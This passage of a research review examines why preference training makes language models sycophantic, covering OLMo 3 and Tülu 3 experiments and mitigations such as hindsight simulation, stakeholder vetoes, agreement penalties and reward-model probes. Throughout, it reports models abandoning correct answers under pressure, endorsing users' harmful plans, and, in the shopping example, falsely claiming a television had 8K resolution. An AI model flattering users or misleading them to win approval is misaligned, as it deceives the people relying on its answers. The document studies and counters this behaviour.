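Qwen3-14B gave way far less often than Llama 3.1 8B, but in the second row it produced a much more sycophantic student because its partner almost never gave way. A developer who checked only the chosen teacher would have wrongly picked Qwen3-14B.

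The last two rows don't fit the explanation. Qwen3-14B was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, but choosing its answers doubled the student's rate, and rejecting them halved it. Across the 16 pairings in the detailed results, the log-ratio correctly predicts whether the student's rate rose or fell in 14. A cruder rule, that the rate rises when the larger teacher's answers are chosen, is also right in 14. Larger models in these families were usually more sycophantic, so the experiment can't fully separate sycophancy from other things that come with size.

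Six related methods that, like DPO, learn from chosen and rejected answers had the same effect. These methods, which include KTO, produced rates between 32% and 45%. Supervised fine-tuning on only the chosen answers raised the rate to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. So the rejected answers contribute a good deal to the effect, even though the model isn't meant to copy them.

### Why the data look harmless

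Someone reading the OLMo 3 pairs would find almost nothing to object to. Only 4% are conversations with more than one turn, and among roughly 260,000 pairs, Blank and colleagues found only 11 in which a user corrected the assistant on a fact. In those 11, users were typically asking for an update the assistant had missed, and both answers in the pair provided it.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how strongly each answer agreed with the user, from 0 to 1. Chosen answers averaged 0.501 and rejected ones 0.511. Anything a model learns from these pairs about giving way to users must therefore come from differences between the teachers that have no obvious connection to giving way and are spread thinly over many pairs.

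The amount of data needed supports the same conclusion. Training on 10,000 random strong-weak pairs raised the student's rate only to 14%. The rate reached 18% with 20,000 pairs, 27% with 50,000 and 31% with 75,000, the last being about the same as the official model's rate. The student's ability to tell chosen from rejected answers followed a similar curve.

This helps explain why filtering fails. Because 75,000 random pairs produce nearly the full effect, a developer could discard more than 70% of the dataset without making the model noticeably less sycophantic. Discarding more would reduce sycophancy, but the student would also learn less of what the developer wanted to teach it.

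Blank and colleagues tried a more selective filter. They computed the average change that DPO made to the model's internal activations on the test questions, then removed the preference pairs whose chosen-minus-rejected activation difference was closest to it in direction. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs this way had reduced a different fault by 63%. Removing 60,000 pairs had little effect on sycophancy.

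They also tried to find the most sycophantic pairs with a method called logit-linear selection, which scores a pair by how much an added instruction, here one to yield to social pressure, makes a model favour the chosen answer over the rejected one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that the method can pick out pairs that look unrelated to a trait and still teach it. In an older preference collection, the method found pairs that made a student more sycophantic. But the 25,000 highest-scoring strong-weak pairs had no more effect than 25,000 random ones under OLMo 3's training settings, and less than three points more under harsher settings.

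The interpretability company Goodfire got similar results from the same data. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge look for sycophantic answers. It flagged less than 1% of the data, and more of the rejected answers than the chosen ones. Removing 30,000 pairs selected with their own probe reduced sycophancy slightly. The text that activated the probe most strongly was mainly formatting and sentence boundaries, and the same was roughly true of a random direction in the model. A penalty during training worked far better than filtering and kept most of DPO's gains.

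### Tülu 3, and what kind of pressure was used

Tülu 3, the institute's earlier assistant, gave way less often on this test after its DPO stage, with the rate falling from 11% to 7%. Its developers had used a GPT judge to select among answers from many models. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced those answers with new ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27%. This is good evidence that the rise in sycophancy comes from how developers produce the pairs rather than from DPO itself.

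The results look different when the user names a wrong option, as in "That's wrong, the answer is B!"

| Model | Gave way to a bare challenge | Gave way when the user named a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 before DPO | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| OLMo 3 after official DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| OLMo 3 with swapped strong-weak labels | 0.6% | 81.7% |
| Tülu 3 before DPO | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3 after official DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
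| Tülu 3 with strong-weak pairs | 27.0% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6% | 59.1% |

OLMo 3 already gave way almost every time a user named an alternative, so DPO could hardly increase that rate. In Tülu 3, the strong-weak pairs made the model give way more often to challenges that named no alternative, but less often to those that did. The claim that these pairs more than double sycophancy is therefore true only of challenges without a named alternative.

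The last row suggests another reading. Qwen3-0.6B hardly ever changed its answer after a bare challenge but switched most of the time when the user supplied a different one. Its low rate therefore probably doesn't reflect firm knowledge, and it may have repeated its previous answer unless the message contained another to copy. If so, the contrast between the teachers could have taught the student to act on the user's latest message, which is usually what a developer wants. The test also required a bare answer without explanation, so a model that had answered correctly could obey "Try again" only by changing its answer. Blank and colleagues didn't test this possibility, but letting the models explain their answers would be a simple way to start.

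Yang and colleagues found much smaller effects with other tests of the same models. OLMo 3's DPO stage raised its sycophancy scores by 3.3 points on factual rebuttals, 2.2 on agreement with opinions and 4.0 on social sycophancy. The factual rebuttals included arguments and citations, and OLMo 3 already gave way to about 60% of them before DPO. Tülu 3's DPO stage lowered its rebuttal score by nearly six points but raised its agreement with opinions by seven.

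### Does this replace the explanation based on raters?

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to mixed pairs, in which only one answer endorses the user's belief. If the chosen answers in OLMo 3's data had agreed with users more often, this theory would explain the result without any hidden signal. Blank and colleagues checked and found the opposite. The agreeing answer was chosen in only 10.6% of the 3,761 mixed pairs where the user's belief was false, and in 87.3% of the mixed pairs where it was true.

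That is far better than in HH-RLHF, where the response that wrongly agreed was preferred in 58% of mixed pairs. A reward fitted to OLMo 3's mixed pairs should discourage endorsing false beliefs, but the trained model abandoned correct answers more often.

The amplification theorems still hold when AI models supply the preferences, because they don't depend on where the reward came from. But they apply to each prompt separately, and the OLMo 3 data contain practically no prompts like those in the test. Anything the model learned about giving way therefore came from other kinds of conversation. An audit of mixed pairs can't detect what it learned there, even if every label in the audit is right.

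Blank and colleagues tested only replies to challenges, so their results don't show whether the same DPO stage made OLMo 3 better at correcting false beliefs stated in a single message, as we would expect from the mixed pairs. If it did, one dataset reduced one kind of sycophancy while increasing another.

Their results also don't rule out that human raters contribute to sycophancy elsewhere, because no person chose between the answers in the strong-weak pairs. Human preferences may have had an indirect effect even here, if they helped make Qwen3-32B more likely to give way. The results do show that a developer can get a more sycophantic model without any rater who likes agreement.

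Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, which in practice could mean having an AI judge select from a large pool of models. This is probably safer than always pairing a strong model with a weak one. But the GPT-judged half of OLMo 3's data still raised the sycophancy rate from 12% to 21%, perhaps because the better answers tended to come from larger and more sycophantic models. The judge's rubric and biases also need checking, because the outcome depends on them.

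## What happens if the comparisons are changed?

Changing the comparisons can reduce sycophancy a lot, but the largest reductions so far are on questions much like those in the training data. Developers have tried adding examples in which the user's opinion is unrelated to the truth, judging answers only after their consequences are known, and asking whether an answer would be acceptable to the other people it affects. Changing who rates the answers is simpler but has been tested less.

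### Examples in which the user's opinion is no guide

If users are right more often than they are wrong, a model that leans towards their view will usually be right too. Wei, Huang and colleagues built training data in which this shortcut doesn't work (*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, 2023). They used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference pairs, but theirs was an early attempt to reduce sycophancy by changing the training examples.

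In one study, researchers turned labelled examples from 17 public language datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They then used a template to add an invented user, such as a 69-year-old linguistics professor, who agreed or disagreed with the claim regardless of its truth. The target answer depended only on whether the claim was true.

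Before training, the researchers tested each model on the claims with the user's opinion removed, and discarded any it got wrong. If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, the target answers are effectively random for it, and it may learn to answer at random whenever a user gives an opinion. A model with 62 billion parameters scored almost perfectly on a later test when the researchers filtered its training data, but behaved erratically when they didn't.

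That test used false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest of Google's Flan-PaLM models rejected nearly all of these when asked directly, but tended to accept them when the user claimed to agree with them. After 1,000 steps of extra training on data that contained no mathematics, the larger models rejected the sums whether or not the user claimed to agree. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, instead accepted every false sum.

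The effect was much weaker on questions of opinion. On the politics, philosophy and AI-research questions from Perez and colleagues, the trained models repeated the user's view between 4.7% and 10.0% less often. For the smallest model the reduction was 8.8%, about a third of the 26% increase that ordinary instruction tuning had caused. The sums were in nearly the same format as the training data, with a professor, a stated opinion and a choice between "agree" and "disagree". Since every sum was false, a model that had learned to disagree with everything would also have passed.

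Later researchers have mostly treated this as a method for questions with a known answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, tried something similar on personal advice, using human replies in place of known answers. For each question, they marked as preferred the candidate answers that took the same stance on the user's behaviour as a human adviser had. The model, Qwen3-8B, learned to rank the training pairs perfectly. But on new questions, 89% of its clear verdicts endorsed what the user had done, compared with 83% before training and about 50% for the human advisers. The method may have failed because one person's reply to a dilemma is a weak substitute for a correct answer.

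### Would different raters help?

If raters often choose a false answer because they share the user's belief, the worst judge of an answer is the person who wrote the prompt, who by definition holds that belief. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on prompt writers' own ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on independent people's ratings.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose raters who hold a misconception choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 35% of the time. As before, the model starts out agreeing in 30% of its answers, and β is 1.

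| Who rates the answers | Agreeing answer wins | Model's agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts' authors | 80% | 63% |
| Strangers, one in five of whom share the misconception | 44% | 25% |
| Strangers, four in five of whom share it | 71% | 51% |

Using independent raters would help more with unusual mistakes than with widely shared ones. It would not stop raters from rewarding support for its own sake.

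The conjecture still seems to lack a direct test. The nearest evidence, a comparison of datasets by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, is mixed. Chatbot Arena's visitors, who rate answers to their own questions, favoured agreement with invalid moral claims more than HH-RLHF's crowdworkers did, but chose wrong agreement slightly less often overall. A better experiment would have both the people who wrote the prompts and strangers rate the same answers, then train a model on each set of ratings.

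There is more direct evidence that the choice of raters affects other behaviours. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), men rated similar responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and models fine-tuned on different groups' ratings behaved differently. Keeping raters' disagreements in the data reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote. A majority vote could plausibly hide useful disagreement about flattery too, but the study did not measure sycophancy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit preference data for biases that come from the rater's state, which a reward model could learn just as it learns a preference for agreement.

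### Reweighting the data

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of raters, and also suggest working with existing ratings. Developers would sort the comparisons by subject, by whether the user's claim was valid and by whether the user seemed open to disagreement, then change how much each category counts so that training doesn't push the assistant to agree in cases that need correction.

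This could work well when raters already prefer corrections to wrong agreement. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 mixed pairs involve valid claims, where the agreeing answer wins 70% of the time, and the other 100 involve invalid claims, where it wins 30% of the time. Agreement wins 66% of the time overall, so a reward model that can't tell valid claims from invalid ones will lean towards agreement in general. If the developer gives the two groups equal weight, agreement wins 50% of the time and that lean disappears.

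But reweighting can't create a preference for correction that the raters never expressed. If raters prefer wrong agreement in 58% of the pairs with invalid claims, as they did in HH-RLHF, no choice of weights brings the overall figure below 58%. In Chatbot Arena, giving more weight to invalid moral claims would make the problem worse, because raters favoured agreement more strongly on those claims than on valid facts. A developer would have to relabel or remove such pairs.

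Bhattacharjee and colleagues have not trained a model on reweighted data. The OLMo 3 results are a reason for caution, because its preference pairs mostly favoured correcting users who were wrong, and training on them still made the model give in to users more often.

Developers who fix the comparisons must also deal with what the model learned earlier. In the three open models that Yang and colleagues studied, the sycophancy score just before preference training was already at least 92% of the score afterwards on every test. They also identified a direction in each model's activations that was associated with sycophancy, and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. For every model, the four datasets that activated this direction most strongly came from supervised fine-tuning.

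So removing a bias towards agreement from the preference data may leave most of the sycophancy in place. Preference training may still be able to reduce it, though. It had little effect in these models partly because nobody had designed the comparisons to strongly discourage sycophancy. To do that, developers need a better judgment of each answer than a rater's immediate impression.

### Judging with hindsight

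*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed collecting feedback after people see the consequences of an assistant's advice. A customer may be delighted with a shop assistant's advice, for example, until the television arrives. Nobody can wait for real consequences across thousands of training examples, so the method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate them.

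In one of their examples, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the specifications, but the customer can't.

| Option | Price | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K |
| B | $1,010 | not specified |
| C | $1,438 | 8K |

A model trained on immediate feedback claimed that B had 8K resolution, and the customer chose it. A model trained with hindsight recommended C.

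The researchers score the true benefit to the customer, which they call utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If only A and C are suitable, C scores 1 and A scores 1,438 / 1,860, or 0.77.

The argument for hindsight depends on whose beliefs determine the feedback. If U(s) is the benefit when the world is in state s, then

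foresight value = average of U(s), with s drawn from the evaluator's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = average of U(s), with s drawn from a simulator that has not seen the conversation.

Suppose the simulator gives B an even chance of having 8K. A customer who believes the false claim expects a benefit of 1 from buying B. A customer who gets an honest answer and buys C expects about 0.85, since B might have been a cheaper suitable choice. Immediate feedback therefore favours the false claim. With hindsight, buying B is worth 0 on average, because it scores 1 half the time and −1 the other half, so the honest answer scores higher. The simulator may be wrong about B, but exaggerating doesn't improve the chatbot's score, because the chatbot's words can't change the simulator's estimate.

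Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on how wrong the comparison can be if the simulation stops after N steps. The error in the difference between two policies is at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the best and worst rewards possible in a step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A short simulation can therefore be enough for a television, but may miss most of what matters about advice whose effects build up slowly.

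The researchers trained the chatbots on 10,000 comparisons for each setting. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger Meta model, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and chose between the two services. With immediate feedback, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true benefit fell to −0.71. With hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and the benefit was 0.18. The method still worked when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, with a benefit of 0.12.

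Two hundred people then tried chatbots based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They received a requirement, asked the chatbots about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the service immediately, and buyers rated it again after learning whether the product met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
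| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most to anyone who trains on user ratings. People liked the two chatbots about equally at the end of the conversation, although one had led many of them to buy the wrong thing. For that chatbot, immediate satisfaction had no detectable relationship with the true benefit. The participants weren't spending their own money and the chatbots' replies were written in advance, so the size of the gap may differ in real shops.

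The hindsight was partial because the evaluator learned only about the chosen product. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the trained model mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks, so feedback based on that purchase alone would not penalise the model for leaving out the cheaper one. Giving the evaluator full information about every option should fix this in a simulated shop, but is harder to do elsewhere.

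The evidence on sycophancy is thin. The researchers trained a model only on shopping, then measured how much its answers shifted when the user's stated preferences changed. The score was 68.5% before training, 70.0% after training on immediate feedback and 66.7% after training with hindsight. Other benefits carried over better, and average accuracy on a set of hallucination tests rose from 44% to 50%.

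Hindsight is also less useful when the outcome doesn't reveal the mistake. Someone who takes antibiotics for flu will usually recover within a week or two anyway, and may credit the antibiotics. To judge the advice fairly, the evaluator would need to know what would have happened without them. Personal disputes are harder still, because the simulator has to predict how other people will react. If it has the same bias towards the user as the assistant, it may predict that the user will turn out to be right.

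### Asking what other people would accept

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that assistants give one-sided personal advice partly because training accounts for only the person asking. Their method, Pluralistic Preference Optimization, trains the model to account for the other people involved. It creates preference pairs in four steps, without human raters or a stronger model. The paper illustrates these steps with a busy researcher who asks whether it is all right to have AI write their conference reviews.

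1. A frozen copy of the model lists people with a stake in the question. It proposes ten, including the researcher's adviser and parents, and keeps three: the authors of the papers under review, the area chair who oversees the reviews, and the researcher's partner.
2. The model being trained writes ten candidate answers. It writes some as usual and some from the point of view of each stakeholder. For others, it first retells the situation from another person's perspective. Without this variety, nearly all the candidates might side with the user. One candidate suggests prioritising self-care, and another asks whether the researcher owes it to colleagues to read their work.
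3. The frozen copy labels each candidate as endorsing the user's plan or pushing back. It then plays the three stakeholders and the user, each of whom accepts or vetoes that stance. In the example, the user accepts the self-care answer, but the authors and the area chair might veto it. All four might accept the answer about colleagues.
4. Any answer that everyone accepts becomes the chosen answer in a pair with one that somebody vetoed.

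The model then trains on these pairs with a variant of DPO that adds a term to the loss:

L = L_DPO − α · log π(y_w | x) / |y_w|,

where |y_w| is the length of the chosen answer and α sets the strength of the extra term. Ordinary DPO can succeed just by making the rejected answer less likely, while this term directly makes the chosen one more likely. The whole process runs three times, with new candidates each time.

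*ELEPHANT* (2025), which introduced the benchmark of that name, had reported that social sycophancy is hard to reduce. The new method did much better. The table shows averages over four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed a user's stated intention to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Supported a user whom Reddit had judged in the wrong | 75.0% | 34.1% |
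| Cleared both sides when each told the same story | 62.9% | 26.6% |
| Distance from the human rate of endorsement on general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |

The figures for harmful intentions and general advice need some explanation, because they count only replies that clearly endorse or criticise the user's action. Before training, Qwen3-8B did either in only 16% of its replies to harmful intentions. Multiplying the paper's figures together gives the shares of all replies:

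| Qwen3-8B | Clearly endorsed the action | Clearly criticised it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intentions, before | 8% | 7% |
| Harmful intentions, after | 2% | 83% |
| General advice, before | 9% | 2% |
| General advice, after | 14% | 15% |

The main change on harmful intentions is that the model began to object. This is an improvement, because users can read silence as approval, but it is different from ceasing to endorse a third of harmful plans. On general advice, clear endorsements became more common, but the endorsement rate fell because criticism increased much more.

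### Does it overcorrect?

The trained Qwen3-8B also blamed more users whom Reddit had judged innocent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that the model can be too critical, but show the size of the increase only in a chart. A combined score that weights both verdicts equally still improved significantly, so the model's judgment got better overall. When both sides of a dispute told their story, it condemned both about as often as it cleared both, so its errors no longer mainly favoured the user.

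The method also has no natural stopping point. On general advice, Qwen3-8B's endorsement rate was 83% after one round of training, 70% after two and 45% after three, which was below the human rate of about 50%. The strength of the extra term, α, also affected the rate. In tuning runs where the human rate was 53%, the model endorsed users 80% of the time with α at 0, 57% at 0.5 and 33% at 0.8. The researchers chose 0.5, partly because it came close to the human rate. The preference pairs need no human labels, but a developer needs an outside standard to decide when to stop.

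The simulated stakeholders vetoed critical answers almost as often as endorsing ones. In the first round, at least one stakeholder vetoed 84% of critical answers and 85% of endorsing ones. By the third round, the figures were 68% and 75%. The stakeholders seem to be necessary, since the endorsement rate rose slightly, to 89%, when the model chose between candidates without them. Asking the untrained model to consider other people lowered the rate only to 68%.

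Training the model to stay neutral did not work as a substitute either. When a user confessed to cheating on a girlfriend he didn't love, the neutral model's reply called his feelings valid and did not address the cheating.

The stakeholders judge only whether an answer endorses or criticises the user, so they rate a tactful objection the same as a cruel one. As a side effect, training on answers written from the stakeholders' points of view led Qwen3-8B to speak as if it were one of the people in the story, for instance by describing its own hurt feelings. It did this in 27% of its replies to harmful intentions, and an extra round of training reduced the rate to 5%.

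The method also needs adjusting for each new model. With the settings for Qwen3-8B, the stakeholders that Llama 3.1 8B simulated vetoed every answer, which left no pairs to train on. The method worked after the researchers had an AI coding agent adjust the settings. Pairs made with Qwen3-8B also reduced sycophancy in the larger Qwen3-32B, so a developer may not have to repeat the expensive simulation for every model.

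Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the four tests, using prompts similar to those in that test. The results therefore don't show how well one assistant would do on all four, or whether it would become too critical of users asking about something else.

Giving everyone a veto is also risky when one of the people involved is the cause of the problem. If a user asks for help leaving a controlling partner, a simulated partner might veto every supportive answer. The user's own veto offers some protection, because the user would probably reject an answer that told them to stay, leaving no training pair for that prompt. But under the instructions for adapting the method to other models, developers can drop the user's vote if it blocks too much criticism. The model could then learn to prefer an answer that takes the partner's side.

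## Can the reward be corrected?

A developer who can't improve the comparisons can still change the score that training derives from them. The most direct correction is an agreement penalty, which subtracts reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. The developer must find a way to recognise such answers and decide how much to subtract.

### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

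Shapira and colleagues worked out how to stop training from making a model more sycophantic while changing as little else as possible. As before, for a prompt where the user is wrong, A is 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for a correction, p is the base policy's rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) among agreeing answers and corrections, respectively.

Call the ordinary RLHF result π_β. The corrected policy must not agree more often than the base policy does. Among all the policies that meet this condition, Shapira and colleagues choose the one closest to π_β, meaning the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π_β). This is a sensible choice because, for any policy π,

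E_π[r] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base) = constant − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_β).

The left-hand side is what RLHF tries to maximise, so the closest policy gives up the least of the original objective.

Now suppose π_β agrees more often than the base policy. Some probability has to move from agreeing answers to corrections. Changing the balance between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, would take the policy further from π_β without reducing agreement. The closest policy therefore leaves those balances alone and scales down every agreeing answer by the same factor. Writing that factor as exp(−βλ) gives

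π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · [r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y)]).

This is exactly what RLHF would produce if the reward were r − λA. The share of agreeing answers is now

p · exp(−βλ) · m₁ / [p · exp(−βλ) · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀].

Reducing it below p would move the policy further from π_β than necessary, so the solution sets it equal to p. That requires exp(−βλ) · m₁ = m₀. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training doesn't increase agreement and no penalty is needed. Both cases fit in one formula:

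λ = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)).

In the earlier worked example, the base policy agreed 30% of the time, the reward gap was 0.405, and nothing else affected the reward. Then m₁/m₀ = exp(0.405β), so λ is 0.405 for any β. Ordinary training raised agreement to 39% at β = 1 and 96% at β = 10. With the penalty, agreement returns to 30% in both cases.

The penalty equals the reward gap in this example only because all agreeing answers share one reward and all corrections share another. In the earlier case of rare, brilliant corrections, the average gap was 0.85, but the formula gives a penalty of 0.68 at β = 0.5, 0.33 at β = 1 and none at β = 2. Subtracting the full 0.85 at β = 1 would cut agreement to 20%, which may be welcome but is a larger cut than the condition requires.

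Strong optimisation also magnifies mistakes in λ. If the penalty in the 30% example is too small by 0.1, agreement ends at 32% when β is 1 and at 54% when β is 10. Halving the original agreement to 15% requires a penalty of 1.29 when β is 1, but 0.49 when β is 10.

### Using one penalty for every prompt

Calculating a separate λ for each prompt would require sampling and scoring many answers to it, and the results might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts where the user is wrong. This penalty guarantees only that agreement doesn't rise on average.

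That average can conceal large differences between prompts. Suppose the model starts at 30% agreement on all prompts, and raters favour agreement by 0.405 on half of them and correction by the same amount on the rest. At β = 10, a single penalty of 0.28 on agreement brings the average back to 30%, but the model now agrees about 60% of the time on the first half and almost never on the second. A developer would do better to estimate separate penalties for a few broad subjects, if there is enough data.

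The penalty must also be switched off when the user is right. For example, raters may doubt a true claim and prefer the agreeing answer in only 55% of comparisons. If the base policy agrees 70% of the time, ordinary training at β = 10 raises that rate to 95%. Applying the 0.405 penalty by mistake lowers the rate to 23% instead, so the model contradicts most users who are right about the claim.

So the method requires knowing whether the user's claim is false as well as whether the answer endorses it. Developers can meet this requirement by writing training prompts around known falsehoods, but the training may not carry over to claims nobody has checked. The method also offers little help with personal disputes.

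Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their correction. They think sycophancy is fairly easy to reduce once a reliable detector exists, but leave open whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the other benefits of preference training than a cruder one. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes a more elaborate GRPO reward, which combines an agreement penalty with separate rewards for holding a position under pressure and for following the evidence in the prompt.

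### Reading the penalty from the reward model

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried a similar penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe to detect sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activations, then subtracted the probe's output S, scaled by λ, from the original reward R to get a corrected reward, R − λS.

Papadatos and Freedman trained the probe on about 400 labelled examples. They found that training on opinion questions alone made it classify any agreement as sycophantic, even agreement that the earth is round. They therefore added questions about whether a film review was positive or negative, and labelled an answer sycophantic only when both the user and the assistant were wrong. The other examples were open-ended questions and comments on poems. The chosen probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly.

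To set λ, they measured how much the reward and the probe's score varied across 32 comments on the same poem. They chose a value that made the penalty vary three-quarters as much as the reward, so that the original reward still counted for more. They did not use the no-increase condition to choose this value, so the penalty may be larger or smaller than the one in the formula.

In the test, a user said they really liked or really disliked a poem and asked for comments. An open model, OpenChat-3.5, wrote up to 32 comments, and best-of-N selection picked one. GPT-4 then judged whether that comment was more positive than one written without the user's opinion in the prompt. The measure of sycophancy was how much more often GPT-4 judged the selected comment more positive when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it.

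Across 300 poems, when the ordinary reward from UltraRM, a public reward model, was used to select the best of N comments, the selected comments became more sycophantic as N grew, whereas the corrected reward made them less sycophantic. With another reward model, Starling-RM, even the ordinary reward reduced sycophancy, and the correction reduced it further.

These results show that a probe can supply a useful penalty, but the test closely resembled the probe's training data. That data included pairs of comments on other poems, in which the sycophantic comment matched the user's enthusiasm or dislike and the other was neutral. The probe may partly have learned to prefer neutral comments, which would shrink the difference between liked and disliked poems without improving the criticism. Papadatos and Freedman didn't measure the quality of the comments. Best-of-32 sampling is also a much milder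 test of the penalty than reinforcement learning.

A newer study gives another reason for caution. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five public reward models, most of them near the top of current rankings, and found that sycophancy persisted. They also tried to remove several biases by finding a direction in the reward model's activations and deleting whatever lay along it:

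h_new = h − (p · h) p,

where h is the activation and p is the direction, scaled to length one. This worked fairly well for biases concerning length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of answers. Fein and colleagues class sycophancy as resistant to the method, probably because it depends on context and overlaps with real signs of quality.

This result suggests that no single direction contains everything that makes an answer sycophantic. It doesn't refute Papadatos and Freedman, who used a penalty instead of deleting a direction. Deletion stops the reward model from using the direction, whereas a penalty lowers the reward for answers the probe marks as sycophantic, which can help even if the probe captures only part of the behaviour.

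### Scoring answers without knowing the truth

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) replaces the reward with one that requires neither correct answers nor an agreement detector. It adapts the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Prelec proposed in 2004 for surveys whose answers nobody can check.

The model answers the same true-or-false question 64 times, with the same user's opinion in the prompt each time. Each response also predicts what percentage of people would answer "true". The reward adds two scores:

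information score = log(actual share giving this answer / predicted share giving it)

prediction score = x̄ · log(y / x̄) + (1 − x̄) · log[(1 − y) / (1 − x̄)].

Here x̄ is the actual share of "true" answers in the group and y is the share predicted in that response. In the information score, the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions, so an answer scores higher when it is more common than the group expected. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

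Suppose a user wrongly insists that a claim is true. Of ten responses, four are "true" and six are "false", and all ten contain the same prediction.

| Predicted share of "true" | Reward for "true", the user's view | Reward for "false" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.24 | +0.16 |
| 30% | +0.27 | −0.18 |

In the first row, "false" is more common than predicted (60% against 50%), so training reinforces it. The second row has the same answers, but the predicted share of "true" is only 30%, so the four responses that gave in to the user earn the higher reward.

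The method is expected to reward honesty because a person's own belief is some evidence of what others believe. Those who think a claim is false expect more people to answer "false" than those who think it is true do. The average prediction mixes both groups, so it tends to understate how common each honest belief is. A response that copies the user doesn't benefit in the same way. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that it receives less reward on average than an honest one if the group is large, the predictions fit the group's behaviour and the responses act like respondents with private beliefs. They don't prove that training will make the model less sycophantic. Honesty here also means matching the model's own beliefs, so the method can't correct an error that the model shares with the user.

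The best-known result is for SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. On a test of only 100 questions, adding the user's opinion changed the model's answer 23% of the time before training and 4% afterwards. Its accuracy when the opinion was included rose from 80% to 93%. The researchers also trained the models separately on conversations with five rounds of pressure, and counted how many rounds each model lasted before giving in.

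| Model | Change in answers altered by the user's opinion (points) | Extra rounds before giving way |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | −19.0 | +0.79 |
| Phi-3-mini | −9.2 | +1.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.7 | +0.28 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.0 | +0.18 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.0 | +0.62 |

On the true-or-false questions, three of the five models didn't clearly improve. Some had less room to, such as Qwen3, which changed its answer on only 10% of questions before retraining. Phi-3 eventually learned to give the same answer to every question, so it could no longer be swayed. The researchers picked an earlier version by hand, using the correct answers, which the method is supposed to work without.

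Where correct answers are available, some methods require less computation. Fine-tuning SmolLM3 on examples like those of Wei and colleagues, in which the user's opinion is unrelated to the correct answer, cut the rate of altered answers to 1% with about one-eightieth of the computation.

It is also unclear why the method works when it does. With the information score alone, SmolLM3 collapsed onto a single answer, as the theory suggests it might. But the prediction score alone reduced altered answers by nearly 14 points, although it does not depend on which answer the response gives. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the instructions contributed, because they told the model it would earn a higher reward for an unexpectedly common answer. Peer Truth Serum, a related rule that does not use predictions, reduced altered answers by 15 points, whereas a version of the Bayesian Truth Serum with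 stronger guarantees for small groups produced no clear reduction. The researchers now think that the extra reward for rarer answers matters more than the proof that honesty earns the highest reward. The method is promising, but so far the experiments cover only small models and closed questions, and the theory only partly explains the results.

### Teaching the reward model to ignore agreement

Another approach changes how the reward model learns, so that agreeing phrases never affect its score. In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), Wang, Zhao and colleagues aim for what they call counterfactual invariance, meaning that the reward would stay the same if only an irrelevant feature of the answer changed.

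No one has a copy of each answer with only that feature changed, so the method uses a weaker condition. It sorts the answers by whether they contain the feature and adds a term to the reward model's loss that grows as the two groups' rewards become easier to tell apart. One version compares all the answers at once. A conditional version compares chosen answers only with other chosen answers, and rejected answers only with other rejected ones.

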